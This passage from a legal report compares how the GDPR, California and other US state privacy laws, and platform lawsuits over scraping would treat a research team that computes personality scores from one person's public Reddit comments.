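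The definition of research could matter as much to the team. The Commission's definition would include work that supports innovation and also serves a commercial interest. Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that Parliament's two lead negotiators have since proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows a broad international definition of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would limit the term to independent work in the public interest. Some other members want to state that training AI can be research, while others want to state that it never is. Depending on who prevails, a company training a trait model could gain most of the research exceptions or lose its claim to any of them.

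Salla and Kaljurand published a joint draft in June 2026 and are working through more than 1,500 amendments to it. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can only then start negotiating with the Council. Until the two agree and the changes take effect, the team has to comply with the current GDPR.

### California and the score

If Joan lives in Sacramento and the team works in the United States, no general federal privacy law applies, and the main state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, covers only businesses, so universities are exempt. It covers a company only if the company has yearly revenue of more than about $26.6 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A start-up that collects 10,000 accounts for its own use would probably have no obligations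 to Joan under this law.

Suppose the team belongs to a large company. California's privacy law excludes "publicly available" information, which since 2023 has included anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. Joan's open comments fit that description, so under that law the team needs no legal ground to collect them and need not consider whether she expected it. In the EU, the fact that the comments are public is one factor in the balancing test and one possible exception for sensitive data.

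California law treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, including "psychological trends, predispositions" and attitudes. A Big Five score closely fits that description. In March 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see such inferences, even if the business drew them from public records. The business does not have to reveal its formula.

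California thus comes close to the view that Joan published her comments but not her neuroticism score. However, the attorney general's opinion concerned government records and predates the broader exclusion for public information. A company could argue that a score computed entirely from public posts now also counts as public. But the opinion treats an inference as new information that the person never supplied, which suggests that the score is not public.

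Even where the law covers the score, Joan has limited control over it. She can see it, ask for a correction, and tell the company not to sell it. Her ordinary right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from her, so the company may not have to delete a score that the team worked out. The rules are stricter for data brokers, which sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect and act on deletion requests from a state website, where Californians can send one request to all brokers. Brokers must delete inferences too. But a broker can only match a request to details such as an email address or phone number, and a dataset of Reddit pseudonyms contains neither.

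A California law in force since 2025 also states that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which resembles the EDPB's view. Another, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. This second law would cover a chatbot that plays characters, but probably not a program that only outputs scores.

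### Newer laws in other states

About twenty states now have general privacy laws. Most resemble each other in excluding public information and letting people opt out of profiling that affects decisions on matters such as jobs or loans. Several recent ones go further on points that matter here:

- Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of such profiling, learn the reason for it and have inaccurate data corrected and the decision reconsidered.
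- Maryland's, which took effect in October 2025, forbids the sale of sensitive data and limits companies to collecting what they need for a product or service that the consumer asked for.
- Connecticut's amendments, in force since July 2026, extend the right of access to inferences and require companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

Colorado's regulations resemble C-184/20 in treating a company's guess about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation as sensitive data, and they generally require consent. Maryland's limit on collection would rule out the Lyon team's approach, because Joan never asked for a personality score. In both states, though, a company can first argue that it used only public information.

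In California, Joan can sue over certain data breaches but mostly depends on the state to enforce the law. In the EU, she can complain to a regulator, go to court or have a group such as noyb represent her.

### Suits by the platforms

In the United States, a team like the one in Lyon would face more legal risk from Reddit than from Joan. The best-known dispute concerned hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public pages probably did not break the main federal anti-hacking law. Seven months later, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

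A contract binds only those who have agreed to it. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages without logging in. In May 2024 another judge dismissed X's complaint against the same company because X did not own its users' posts and could not use its terms to create something like a private copyright in them. The team would therefore face less legal risk if it never opened a Reddit account, but this would not protect Joan.

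Platforms have since tried other arguments. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract and interference with its servers, alleging that Anthropic's bots kept visiting the site after Anthropic said it had blocked them. In October 2025, Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three firms that it accused of taking Reddit content from Google's results, under a law against circumventing technical protections.

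Reddit earns money by licensing its users' comments, so these suits mainly protect its business, though they can also benefit users. In the Anthropic case, Reddit told the court that its licensed partners must honour deletions and that a scraper has no way to learn of them. If Joan deleted her comments about her brother, a licensed company would have to remove them, while the team would keep its copy. But she is not a party to the lawsuit, and any damages would go to Reddit.

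Terms of service have less force against universities in the EU. EU copyright law lets research organisations copy and analyse material for scientific research if they have lawful access to it, and contracts cannot override that right. A French university could ignore a clause in Reddit's terms that forbids such analysis, although it would still need to comply with the GDPR. An American university has no equivalent right to override the contract, but California's privacy law would not apply to it, even if it collected data from people living in California.
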